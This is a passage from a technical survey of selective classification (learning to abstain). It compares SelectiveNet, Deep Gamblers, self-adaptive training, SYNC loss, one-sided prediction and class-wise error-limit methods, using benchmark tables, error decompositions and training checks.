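Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, on house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and on photographs of cats and dogs. They compared it with softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes per image, both applied to a network trained in the usual way. All the methods used VGG-16, a standard image network, as the body.

| Data | Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax response | Monte Carlo dropout |
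|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| House numbers | 95% | 1.40% | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| House numbers | 80% | 0.53% | 0.61% | 0.61% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 1.62% | 1.91% | 1.92% |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.35% | 0.68% | 0.55% |

These large relative gains are calculated from small numbers of errors. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet got about 22 of 7,000 answers wrong and softmax response about 29. On cats and dogs at 80% coverage, they got about 14 and 27 of 4,000 wrong, respectively.

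The case for a selection head is clearer in regression, where the network predicts a number and has no softmax score to threshold. On a set of 1,030 concrete samples, SelectiveNet's mean squared error in predicting strength was 27.9 at 70% coverage, compared with 33.7 for Monte Carlo dropout.

Each row of the table needs its own SelectiveNet, because each network is trained for one coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested networks at coverages they weren't trained for by resetting their thresholds. Small changes did no harm. At 80% coverage, networks trained for 90% had 0.79% error, slightly better than the 0.86% of networks trained for 80%. But at 70% coverage, the networks trained for 90% had 0.51% error, worse than softmax response on an ordinary network. If the required coverage may change by more than about ten points, the designer should expect to train again. If the requirement is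 an error limit, the designer must also search for a coverage that meets it. Gangrade and colleagues used SelectiveNet as a baseline at fixed error levels, and tuned its settings and threshold by brute force on validation data.

### Abstention as an extra class

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) adds one more output to the softmax instead of a separate head. A gambler divides a stake among the classes and may keep part of it in hand. Each unit bet on the true class pays $o$, and the other bets are lost. If $p_y$ is the share on the true class and $p_0$ the share kept back, the loss is

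$$-\log\!\Big(p_y+\frac{p_0}{o}\Big),$$

and the system abstains when $p_0$ is large. A higher payoff $o$ makes betting more attractive, so the network keeps back less.

With two classes and $o=2$, if the more probable class has probability 0.9, the lowest expected loss comes from betting 0.8 on it and keeping 0.2. At probability 0.6, it comes from betting 0.2 and keeping 0.8. In general, for payoffs between 1 and 2, the ideal reserve is $o\,r(x)/(o-1)$, up to a maximum of 1. An ideal Deep Gamblers network therefore ranks inputs by $r(x)$, exactly as softmax response would with true probabilities. Any advantage over softmax response must come from how the two methods learn from limited data.

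The payoff stays the same for every example throughout training. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also uses an extra output, but uses the network's own predictions to set how much each example trains that output. Each example starts with full weight on its label. After every pass through the data, that weight moves a little towards the probability the network currently gives the label, and any weight the label loses goes to abstention. The longer *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) keeps 99% of the old weight at each of 300 passes. If the network keeps giving a mislabeled photograph's label a probability of 0.2, the label's weight falls from 1 to about 0.5 after 100 passes, with the other half on abstention.

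On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, self-adaptive training had 1.93% error, compared with 2.19% for Deep Gamblers, 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response. The figures for the three older methods came from the original papers, so the networks were not all trained in one controlled experiment.

### Discarding the learned score

If these methods beat softmax response, the reason could be a better acceptance rule or a better classifier. Leo Feng and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023). They trained networks by the methods above, then discarded the learned selection score and ranked inputs by the same network's softmax response. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a harder dataset with 100 image classes. The table gives selective risk under each score.

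| Data | Coverage | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, softmax | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
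| ImageNet-100 | 10% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% |

The predictor is the same in each pair of columns, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. On CIFAR-100, reducing coverage from 50% to 10% barely lowers the error under SelectiveNet's own score, so the score is almost no help in identifying which inputs in the top half are most likely to be classified correctly. On a third set, photographs of 196 types of car, SelectiveNet's two scores did about equally well.

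Mishra and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. A large network can fit nearly all its training examples, including those that resemble the test images it will get wrong. Suppose the four losses in the batch above had all shrunk to between 0.001 and 0.003. The part of the gradient that distinguishes the inputs would be below 0.001, while a five-point shortfall in coverage would push every score up with a gradient of 0.8. Training therefore pushes the selection head strongly towards accepting inputs and gives it almost no information about which ones are difficult. Its scores saturate, crowding together near one end of the scale.

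SYNC adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that penalizes the squared difference between the selection score and the largest softmax probability. That probability still varies between examples after the losses have become small, so the selection head continues to get a training signal. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, the error under the learned score fell from 10.4% to 4.0%. On ImageNet-100 it fell to 3.3%, compared with 5.6% under the same network's softmax response and 4.5% under SelectiveNet's. A learned score can therefore give lower error than softmax response, though at 10% coverage SelectiveNet's softmax response still did better.

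This comparison does not show whether selective training was worthwhile, because it uses softmax response only on networks trained by selective methods. Showing that would also require testing softmax response on an ordinary network.

### A benchmark with ordinary networks included

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They tuned each method, set its threshold on a calibration set, and measured its error among accepted inputs at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. To compare results across easy and hard datasets, they divided each error by the error of always predicting the most common class on the same accepted inputs.

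An ensemble of ten ordinary networks with different random starting points ranked first at every coverage. Its score was the average of the networks' softmax responses. A single ordinary network with softmax response was close behind. At 70% coverage with more than two classes, the relative error was 0.117 for the ensemble and 0.127 for the single network. At the same coverage with two classes, the single network and the ensemble were about equal (0.363 and 0.365), while Deep Gamblers had a relative error of 0.564.

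Most of the ranked methods are not statistically distinguishable. The leading group contained 8 to 14 methods with no significant differences among them, depending on the coverage and the type of task. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, when used with their own scores, each performed significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison, but SelectiveNet with softmax response did not.

Pugnana and colleagues used one network architecture per dataset and one split into training and test data. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the test set, so their significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. They also tuned SelectiveNet at only three coverages to save computing time. Still, given their result, a designer who proposes a selection head should show that it beats softmax response on an ordinary network trained with equal care. The computation required is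 not a strong argument against the ensemble either, since the same ten networks work at every coverage, while SelectiveNet would need seven to cover the benchmark's targets.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Whether any training method can help depends on why the accepted answers are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot start from an upper bound on accuracy, computed with knowledge of which answers are right. If a network is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, a perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, so accuracy among accepted inputs would be 100% up to coverage $a$ and $a/\phi$ at any higher coverage $\phi$. The SelectiveNet in Mishra and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison was right on 77.9% of images, so a perfect ranking would leave no errors at 70% coverage. Ranking by SelectiveNet's own score left about 850 errors among 7,000 accepted answers, and ranking by its softmax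 response left about 620.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the distance to the ceiling by a sum of five sources:

1. Label noise, which makes even the best predictor wrong on some inputs.
2. Approximation error, the further mistakes of a network that falls short of the best predictor.
3. Ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs.
4. Statistical noise from a finite sample.
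5. Imperfect optimization and changes in the data between training and use.

Their formula for the second source has a flaw. It takes the difference between the probability that the answer is right and the probability that the true label is 1. These are equal whenever the network answers "1", so the formula gives zero even if that answer is usually wrong. A corrected version uses the pointwise error $r^*(x)$ of the best possible predictor. Let $A$ be the inputs that the system accepts and $A^*$ the equally large set with the lowest $r(x)$. Leaving sampling and shift aside, selective risk then splits exactly:

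$$S=\underbrace{E[r^*(X)\mid A^*]}_{\text{label noise}}+\underbrace{E[r(X)-r^*(X)\mid A^*]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E[r(X)\mid A]-E[r(X)\mid A^*]}_{\text{ranking}}.$$

For coverage up to $a$, the ceiling is 100%, so this sum is also the full gap to the ceiling. No training method can remove the first term. SelectiveNet tries to reduce the second by concentrating on inputs it will accept, and the third by using a selection head. In Mishra and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the selection head made the third term larger than it would have been if the softmax had been used to select inputs.

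Rabanser and Papernot compared remedies for ranking error on CIFAR-100 with a small network and two larger ones. Self-adaptive training helped slightly, and an ensemble of five networks helped most. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, hardly helped, though it can alter the order a little. For example, if one input has probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and another has 0.58 with the rest spread evenly over 21 other classes, a temperature of one half changes their top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.98, which reverses their order.

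To test for ranking error, the designer trains a second model to predict, from the first network's features, whether that network's answer is right. If the second model predicts correctness better than the existing confidence score, the features contain usable information that the score lacks, and a better ranking is possible. If it does no better, a larger network or cleaner labels are more promising than another selection method.

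### Better answers or better abstentions

Language models raise the same question in a new form, because developers can train them to say "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare this kind of training with thresholding a confidence score. They count errors relative to the model before any such training:

$$\text{errors left}=\text{errors before}-\text{net corrections}-\text{errors withheld}.$$

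Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If a threshold withholds 30 of its answers, 24 wrong and 6 right, 16 errors remain among the 70 it gives, or 23%. If a trained model withholds answers to the same 30 questions and also corrects four of the remaining errors, 12 remain, or 17%. The trained model's error is lower because it corrected those four answers, not because it chose better questions to withhold.

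Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern with TruthRL, a method that rewards a right answer with 1, a wrong one with −1 and an abstention with 0. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model had answered wrongly. Thresholding the original model's scores gave 84.6% with the strongest score they tried in that comparison, which is based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, and 59.5% with a simple probability score. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from corrected answers.

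They then trained the models for accuracy alone and thresholded a separately fitted confidence score. At equal coverage, this approach had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and beat it in 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, and a score fitted before training may not work afterward, so the designer has to refit it.

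A threshold also lets users adjust coverage. TruthRL's rewards amount to Chow's rule with $c=0.5$, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Changing the reward for abstaining should move that cut-off, but TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards.

The same accounting applies roughly to the older image results. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 90% coverage, self-adaptive training left about 174 errors and softmax response about 260. At full coverage, they made 605 and 679 errors. Of the 86 fewer errors that self-adaptive training left at 90% coverage, 74 came from classifying more images correctly and 12 from withholding more wrong answers. Deep Gamblers withheld about 415 errors, slightly fewer than softmax response at 419. This comparison slightly understates how well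 the newer methods select errors to withhold, because a more accurate network has fewer errors left to find. But it suggests that their extra output helped mainly by improving how the classifier was trained.

### Checks during training

A designer who trains a selection head can detect most failures with held-out data. The simplest check is to compare achieved coverage with the target, both before and after resetting the threshold. Pugnana and colleagues found that coverage seldom fell far below the target once they calibrated the threshold. Coverage that is still far from the target after calibration therefore suggests a fault in the data split, a change in the inputs, or tied scores.

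Tied selection scores are a symptom of saturation. In single-precision arithmetic, the function that produces the score rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and no threshold can separate inputs that all score 1. Ranking by the raw value before that function removes the ties but does not make an uninformative selection head informative. On a plot of selective risk against coverage, if the head's curve flattens at low coverage while the curve for the same network's softmax response keeps falling, the head has learned too little about difficulty.

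If the network overfits to the inputs it accepts, its selective risk will be higher on held-out data than on training data at the same coverage. If the auxiliary head is as accurate as the prediction head on accepted held-out inputs, specialization has not improved accuracy. The designer should also look at the rejected inputs before lowering the threshold of a finished system. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the features of a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage and found that rejected images from different classes were mixed together, whereas an ordinary network separated them fairly well. They suggest that SelectiveNet does not use capacity to separate images it will reject, so the labels it predicts for those images deserve less trust.

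Testing on held-out data from the usual source does not show how a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs. Pugnana and colleagues gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which an ideal system would always reject. No method rejected all the random pictures on every dataset, and for one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random pictures.

The last check is the mix of classes among accepted inputs. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data, SelectiveNet had the strongest bias against that class of all 18 methods. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of accepted inputs averaged 0.375 times its share of the data, so SelectiveNet accepted roughly 26% of that class's inputs. SelectiveNet's loss has a single coverage target for all inputs, so the network can meet that target while abstaining on most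 of a rare class.

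## Training with a limit for each class

Unlike SelectiveNet, some training methods give each class its own term in the loss. These methods differ in which errors each term counts, and therefore in what they can guarantee about a class.

### One region per class

Gangrade and colleagues learn a region $S_k$ of the input space for each class $k$. The system answers $k$ inside $S_k$ and abstains on inputs outside all the regions. An input in $S_k$ whose true class is not $k$ is a false member of that region, and the system answers it wrongly. Joint error is therefore a sum with one term per predicted class:

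$$J=\sum_k P(X\in S_k,\ Y\ne k).$$

The aim is to maximize coverage while keeping this sum at or below $\varepsilon$. The difficulty is that the regions must not overlap, so enlarging one may mean shrinking another. Gangrade and colleagues drop that requirement. If $\varepsilon$ is divided into shares $\alpha_k\varepsilon$, with the $\alpha_k$ adding up to at most one, each class then has a separate problem:

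$$\max_{T_k}\ P(X\in T_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(X\in T_k,\ Y\ne k)\le\alpha_k\varepsilon.$$

They call this one-sided prediction. Each problem looks for the largest region with few false members.

If the resulting regions $T_k$ overlap, the system must assign each shared input to one class. This assignment only removes inputs from regions, so joint error stays within $\varepsilon$. Gangrade and colleagues prove that coverage is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best possible.

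A slightly different count gives an even smaller loss. An input has only one true class, so if it lies in $N$ regions, it is a false member of at least $N-1$ of them. Adding up the sizes of the regions counts that input $N-1$ extra times. The total overcount is therefore at most the total share of false members, which is at most $\varepsilon$. Allowing regions to overlap cannot lower the maximum total size, so the sizes add up to at least the best coverage with separate regions. The true coverage is then at most $\varepsilon$ below that best coverage. With a limit of 0.5%, the relaxation loses at most half a percentage point of coverage.

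One-sided prediction splits a joint limit by predicted class, so it does not bound Lei's class error. It can use whichever split gives the most coverage. The screening system in the running example has one-sided errors of only 0.8% of all inputs for wrong "positive" answers and 1.0% for wrong "negative" answers, but its class error for positives is 10%.

With two classes, a designer can set a class limit by choosing the split, because every wrong "negative" is a positive. If positives are 10% of inputs, limiting wrong "negative" answers to 0.5% of all inputs keeps the class error for positives at or below 5%. With three or more classes, the wrong answers "k" come from several true classes, so a limit on them no longer corresponds to a limit for a single true class.

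### One network and two settings

To train the regions, Gangrade and colleagues give each class $k$ a score $f_k(x)$ between 0 and 1 and replace the counts with logarithmic losses. For each class, training lowers the average of $-\log f_k$ over examples of that class while keeping the average of $-\log(1-f_k)$ over all other examples below an allowance $b_k$.

The first average leaves out examples of other classes, although strictly it should include them, because those that fall in the region count toward its size. On these examples $f_k$ should be near zero, where $-\log f_k$ is huge and very sensitive to small changes in $f_k$. Leaving them out makes training more stable but raises the proven bound on lost coverage from $2\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$.

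Training each class separately would require one network per class and a search over every combination of allowances. With 30 candidate values for each of ten classes, there are about 590 trillion combinations. Instead, all the classes share one network, whose $K$ outputs pass through a softmax. The training objective is the Lagrangian

$$\sum_k\left[\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}-\log f_k(x_i)\;+\;\lambda_k\left(\frac1{n_{\ne k}}\sum_{i:\,y_i\ne k}-\log\big(1-f_k(x_i)\big)-b_k\right)+\mu\, b_k\right],$$

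where $n_k$ is the number of examples of class $k$ and $n_{\ne k}$ the number of all others. Training lowers this objective by changing the network and the allowances, and raises it by changing the multipliers $\lambda_k\ge0$. If region $k$ exceeds its allowance, $\lambda_k$ grows and its false members count for more. The designer sets $\mu$, the price of each unit of allowance. The derivative with respect to $b_k$ is $\mu-\lambda_k$, so training can settle only when every $\lambda_k$ equals $\mu$. A higher $\mu$ gives smaller regions with fewer false members.

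Training starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. It updates the last layer in every pass through the data but the shared layers only in every twentieth pass, which preserves most of the features already learned. After training, the system answers with the highest-scoring class if that class's score reaches a threshold $t$, which is the same for all classes.

That leaves two settings to tune, $\mu$ and $t$. Gangrade and colleagues tried 30 values of $\mu$ and 100 of $t$, and kept the pair with the highest coverage among those that met the error limit on validation data. Only changing $\mu$ requires retraining. On CIFAR-10, the same $\mu$ was best for all 20 error targets, so they needed only one network, with a different threshold for different targets.

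### Coverage at low error targets

The table gives coverage at several limits on joint error, using the same network architecture for every method.

| Data | Target error | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
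| House numbers | 2% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 0.5% | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 2% | 90.5% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

At the 0.5% target on CIFAR-10, one-sided prediction answered about 480 more of the 10,000 test images than softmax response, with about the same number of errors (51 and 53). Gangrade and colleagues had meant to search payoffs from 1 to 10 for Deep Gamblers, but the figures come from a search between 1 and 2. When they repeated the search over the wider range with the same number of values, Deep Gamblers' coverage at this target fell to 56.1%, because the best payoffs lay below 2 and the new grid had fewer values there.

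The gain on CIFAR-10 comes from ranking the images better. When no images were rejected, the one-sided network misclassified 9.74% of them, slightly more than the ordinary network's 9.58%. At 90% coverage, the one-sided network's error was 4.67%, compared with 6.52% for softmax response.

The softmax baseline looks weak, though. Abstaining on nearly 5% of images lowered its error only from 9.58% to 8.74%. In the earlier experiments on the same images, softmax response at 95% coverage lowered error from about 6.8% to 4.55%. Some of the advantage of one-sided prediction may therefore come from how this baseline was trained or thresholded.

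The regions overlapped on at most 0.09% of images. At the 0.5% target they could not overlap, because the chosen thresholds were between 0.89 and 0.98, and softmax outputs sum to one, so two of them cannot both exceed one half.

These results are also consistent with a large error in one class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so if all 51 errors were in one class, its class error would be 5.1%, ten times the joint limit.

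### Training under limits on class error

Lei's plug-in method estimates the probability of each class and then sets a threshold for each. Kalan and colleagues instead learn the two candidate regions directly, subject to Lei's limit for each class. They learn two scores, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and put an input in the region for class $k$ when $f_k(x)\ge0$. The system abstains when both scores are at least zero.

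Counts of errors and abstentions change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot use them. One replacement is the hinge function $h(u)=\max(0,\,1+u)$, which is at least 1 whenever $u\ge0$. For each class, training keeps the average of $h(-f_k)$ over that class's examples at or below the limit $\varepsilon_k$, with a small slack. This average is never lower than the share of the class's examples that fall outside its region, so a network that meets the hinge limit on the training data also keeps that share within the limit on the same data.

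For abstention, Kalan and colleagues offer two losses:

$$\text{additive:}\ \max\big(0,\ h(f_0)+h(f_1)-1\big),\qquad\text{product:}\ h(f_0)\,h(f_1).$$

Both are at least 1 whenever the system abstains, but they treat definite answers differently.

| $f_0$ | $f_1$ | What the system does | Additive loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | answers "positive" | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | answers "positive" | 3 | 0 |
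| 0 | 0 | abstains | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | abstains | 3 | 4 |

The additive loss is as high for a confident "positive" as for a clear abstention, because one large score is enough to raise it. The product fits the definition of abstention better, because abstention requires the input to lie in both regions and the product is small when either score is well below zero. The advantage of the additive loss is that it is convex when the surrogate is convex, such as the hinge, and the scores are linear in the parameters, so gradient descent does not get stuck in a poor local minimum. The product is generally not convex.

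The training algorithm uses a single multiplier $\lambda$. At each step it computes how far each class is over its limit, takes the larger excess $g$, and changes the network to lower the abstention loss plus $\lambda g$, so the penalty applies only to the class furthest over its limit. The multiplier rises while $g$ is positive. At the end, the algorithm moves the parameters once to the nearest point that meets both limits on the training data. The convergence proof covers only the convex additive case, so it does not apply to the neural networks in the experiments.

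### How much data the limits require

Suppose the designer could minimize the actual number of abstentions in the training data, under limits on the actual class errors. How well the result generalizes to new inputs depends on the family of regions the designer searches. The family's VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of points that it can divide into "inside" and "outside" in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, $d=3$.

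With $n$ training examples, $n_k$ of them from class $k$, Kalan and colleagues show that with high probability

$$E_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k+C\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_k}{n_k}},\qquad \text{abstention}\ \le\ \text{best possible}+C\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}},$$

leaving out smaller terms for the confidence level. The best possible rate is the lowest in the family under the exact limits, and $C$ is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. The formulas therefore describe how the excess shrinks but do not predict its size.

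The margin on class error depends on the number of examples of that class. If 100 of 10,000 training examples are positive, the margin for positives is about seven times as large as the margin for abstention. Adding more negatives would not reduce the margin for positives.

No method can improve on this rate for every population. Kalan and colleagues prove this by constructing a hard case with about $d/2$ pairs of inputs. In each pair, one input is slightly more common among negatives and the other slightly more common among positives. A learner that knew which was which could meet both limits without abstaining. But the relative difference in frequency is only of size $\sqrt{d/n}$, about as large as the random variation in the counts, so a learner will guess many pairs wrong. Each wrong guess leaves a region with slightly too little of its class. To make up the shortfall, the learner has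 to add inputs that the other region already contains, and it abstains on those. The resulting excess abstention is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. Populations with a clearer separation between the classes can be much easier.

### When a slightly stricter limit forces total abstention

The upper bound lets class errors exceed their limits a little. Kalan and colleagues show that training with a slightly lower limit to remove this excess can be disastrous.

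Suppose there are only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the classes are equally common. Input $a$ accounts for 95% of positives and 5% of negatives, and input $b$ for the rest. A system that answers "positive" on $a$ and "negative" on $b$ has an error rate of exactly 5% in each class, so it meets 5% limits without ever abstaining. If the limits drop to 4.9%, the region for negatives must also include $a$, and the region for positives must also include $b$. Both regions then contain both inputs, so the system abstains on every input.

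Their remedy is to randomize. Suppose the learned region for a class has an error of at most $\varepsilon_k+s_k$, where $s_k$ is the excess. The system uses that region with probability

$$q_k=\frac{\varepsilon_k}{\varepsilon_k+s_k}$$

and otherwise uses a region that contains every input, which has no error. The average class error is then at most $q_k(\varepsilon_k+s_k)=\varepsilon_k$. In the two-input example with 4.9% limits, $q_k=0.98$ for both classes, and the system abstains on only 2% of inputs on average.

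Randomizing can greatly increase abstention when the excess is large compared with the limit. With a 5% limit and a one-point excess in both classes, $q_k$ is 5/6, and abstention can rise by up to 33 percentage points. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draws. If the designer draws once and deploys the result, the deployed system may have an error of 6%. Drawing again for each input avoids this, but two identical patients may then get different treatment.

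Such a sudden jump is unlikely when scores are continuous, because a slightly stricter limit then usually moves a boundary only slightly. It is a real risk when the scores take only a few values.

### Results at 5% limits

Kalan and colleagues compared their method with Lei's on six datasets, setting both class limits at 5% and averaging over ten runs. The figures below are for neural networks with the hinge loss.

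| Data | Abstention, Lei's method | Abstention, additive | Abstention, product | Class errors, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35.1% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 4.7%, 5.4% |
| Telescope events (MAGIC) | 59.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 4.2%, 4.9% |
| Brain signals, one subject | 22.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.6%, 4.0% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| Motor faults | 28.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 4.4%, 5.4% |
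| Simulated bell curves | 60.4% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 6.1%, 5.2% |

The product loss led to less abstention than the additive loss on every dataset except the brain signals, where both abstention rates were below 1%. But it kept both average class errors within 5% only on the telescope data. Lei's method also slightly exceeded 5% on some datasets, with errors of 5.3% and 5.4% on the vowel sounds.

Exceeding an error limit lowers the abstention rate, which makes a method look better than it should. In the earlier example with two bell curves, raising both limits from 5% to 6% lowers abstention from 31% to 27%. An excess of this size could explain a few percentage points of the differences in the table, but not a drop from 60% to 41%. On the simulated data, a version of the product loss with a squared hinge had class errors of 5.1% and 4.8% and abstained on only 44.2% of inputs.

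Both classes in the simulated data follow known ten-dimensional distributions, so the lowest possible abstention rate can be calculated. It is about 33% with a 5% error limit for each class. With 7,000 training examples, the abstention rate was about 11 percentage points above this minimum for the squared-hinge network and about 27 points above it for Lei's method.

On the brain signals, Lei's method abstained on an average of 22.9% of inputs, but this average is misleading because the standard deviation was 41 points. Two runs that abstained on everything and eight that abstained on about 4% would give almost exactly these figures. The method may have worked reasonably well in most runs and failed completely in a few.

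The methods compared differ in their models as well as their training, since Lei's method used nonparametric probability estimates and the new method used neural networks. A fairer test of training under the limits would include an ordinary network with a separate threshold for each class. Under Lei's population result, such thresholds are optimal if the network ranks the inputs correctly, so some of the improvement may come from a better ranking rather than from training under the limits.

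### Minimizing the average error across classes

Designers sometimes have no particular limit in mind for each class but want to prevent the common classes from dominating the result. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, minimize the balanced error, which gives each class or group of classes equal weight however rare it is. They count errors among accepted inputs and add a price $c$ for abstaining:

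$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K A_k+c\,(1-\phi).$$

Here $A_k$ is the accepted class error. This objective sets no limit on the error in any class. With two classes, an average error of 10.5% could mean 10.5% in each, or 1% in one and 20% in the other.

The best rule for this objective differs from Chow's because accepting an input changes the denominator of its class's error. Let $a_k$ be the share of all inputs that are accepted and truly of class $k$, and let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ at $x$. Differentiating the objective gives the cost of accepting a little more of the inputs at $x$ with answer $j$:

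$$\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{k\ne j\}-A_k}{K\,a_k}.$$

The system should choose the answer with the lowest loss and abstain if that loss is above $c$. A wrong answer for a class with few accepted inputs has a large loss because $a_k$ is small. A right answer for such a class has a negative loss because it lowers the class's error rate by increasing the denominator.

In the screening example, the system accepted 800 negatives and 50 positives out of 1,000 inputs, so a missed positive carries 16 times the penalty of a false alarm. With $c=0.1$ and the example's error rates of 1% and 20%, the system following the formula would answer "negative" when the probability of a positive is below 1.3%, answer "positive" when it is above about 20%, and abstain in between. Chow's rule with the same $c$ would use thresholds of 10% and 90%. Moving to the new thresholds would change the accepted shares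 and error rates, so the designer would have to recompute the penalties and repeat.

With two classes, the optimal rule always has one fixed threshold for each answer. With more classes, the threshold on the top class depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a common shortcut does not always give the optimal rule. The shortcut is to train the network with each class weighted by the inverse of its frequency and then apply Chow's rule. The weights are based on class frequencies among all inputs, so in the example a missed positive would count only 9 times as much as a false alarm.

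### Experiments with many rare classes

Their own method changes only the rule that turns the trained network's probabilities into answers. It starts with a guess at each group's accepted share, applies the rule, measures the new shares and repeats. The experiments repeat this ten times. With two groups, the method has one more parameter to tune on validation data. A second version aims to minimize the worst group's error by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever group has the higher error.

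They tested both on versions of three image collections in which many classes are rare. The rare group contained every class with at most 20 training images, which made up 3% of CIFAR-100, 2% of ImageNet and 12% of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The table gives the area under the curve of error against abstention rate, so lower is better. The first figure in each cell uses the average of the two groups' errors, and the second uses the worse group's error.

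| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Chow's rule | 0.509, 0.883 | 0.409, 0.685 | 0.131, 0.162 |
| Network trained with balanced weights, Chow's rule | 0.359, 0.570 | 0.213, 0.274 | 0.111, 0.114 |
| Network trained for the worst group, Chow's rule | 0.325, 0.333 | 0.197, 0.211 | 0.110, 0.117 |
| Ordinary network, new rule for average error | 0.292, 0.416 | 0.205, 0.248 | 0.108, 0.118 |
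| Ordinary network, new rule for worst group | 0.287, 0.321 | 0.198, 0.213 | 0.108, 0.113 |

The first row and the last two use the same ordinary network, so the improvement between them comes entirely from the decision rule. Retraining the network for the worst group worked about as well on ImageNet and iNaturalist. Chow's rule still had the lowest error when every input counted equally, as theory predicts.

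Narasimhan and colleagues had unusually good validation data for a problem with rare classes. They took the data from the original test sets, which have equal numbers of images in every class, and reweighted the images to match the training frequencies. A rare CIFAR-100 class therefore had about 20 validation images, as many as a common one. A designer who collects validation data in the usual way would have far fewer images of rare classes for tuning.

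Using two groups also hides differences within each group. A system could have a low error for the rare classes as a whole while getting most of its answers wrong for one of them. Splitting the classes into more groups would reveal this, but each added group means another parameter to tune and less data for tuning each one.

### What to check during training

The training loss does not reliably show whether a network meets its limits, because it uses a substitute for the error and is computed on examples the network has already fitted. The designer should regularly measure each class's actual error on held-out data, using the same denominator as the specification. For one-sided prediction, this means regrouping the wrong answers by true class.

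These measurements are less precise for classes with fewer held-out examples. If the true class error is 5%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples of the class and 0.7 points with 1,000. In Kalan and colleagues' experiments, the test sets for spinal disorders had only 30 normal patients, so each additional error raised that class's error rate by 3.3 points.

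In Kalan and colleagues' algorithm, a multiplier $\lambda$ that is still rising late in training means that at least one class remains over its limit on the training data. The limits may be too strict for the network, or training may need more time.

The designer should train the model several times with different random starting points and examine every run. On the telescope data, random variation in a test set of that size would alone give class errors a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Between runs, the errors in the two classes varied by 0.5 and 0.6 points with Lei's method, by 0.9 in both classes with the product loss, and by 2.0 and 2.3 with the additive loss. Most of the variation with the additive loss therefore came from training.

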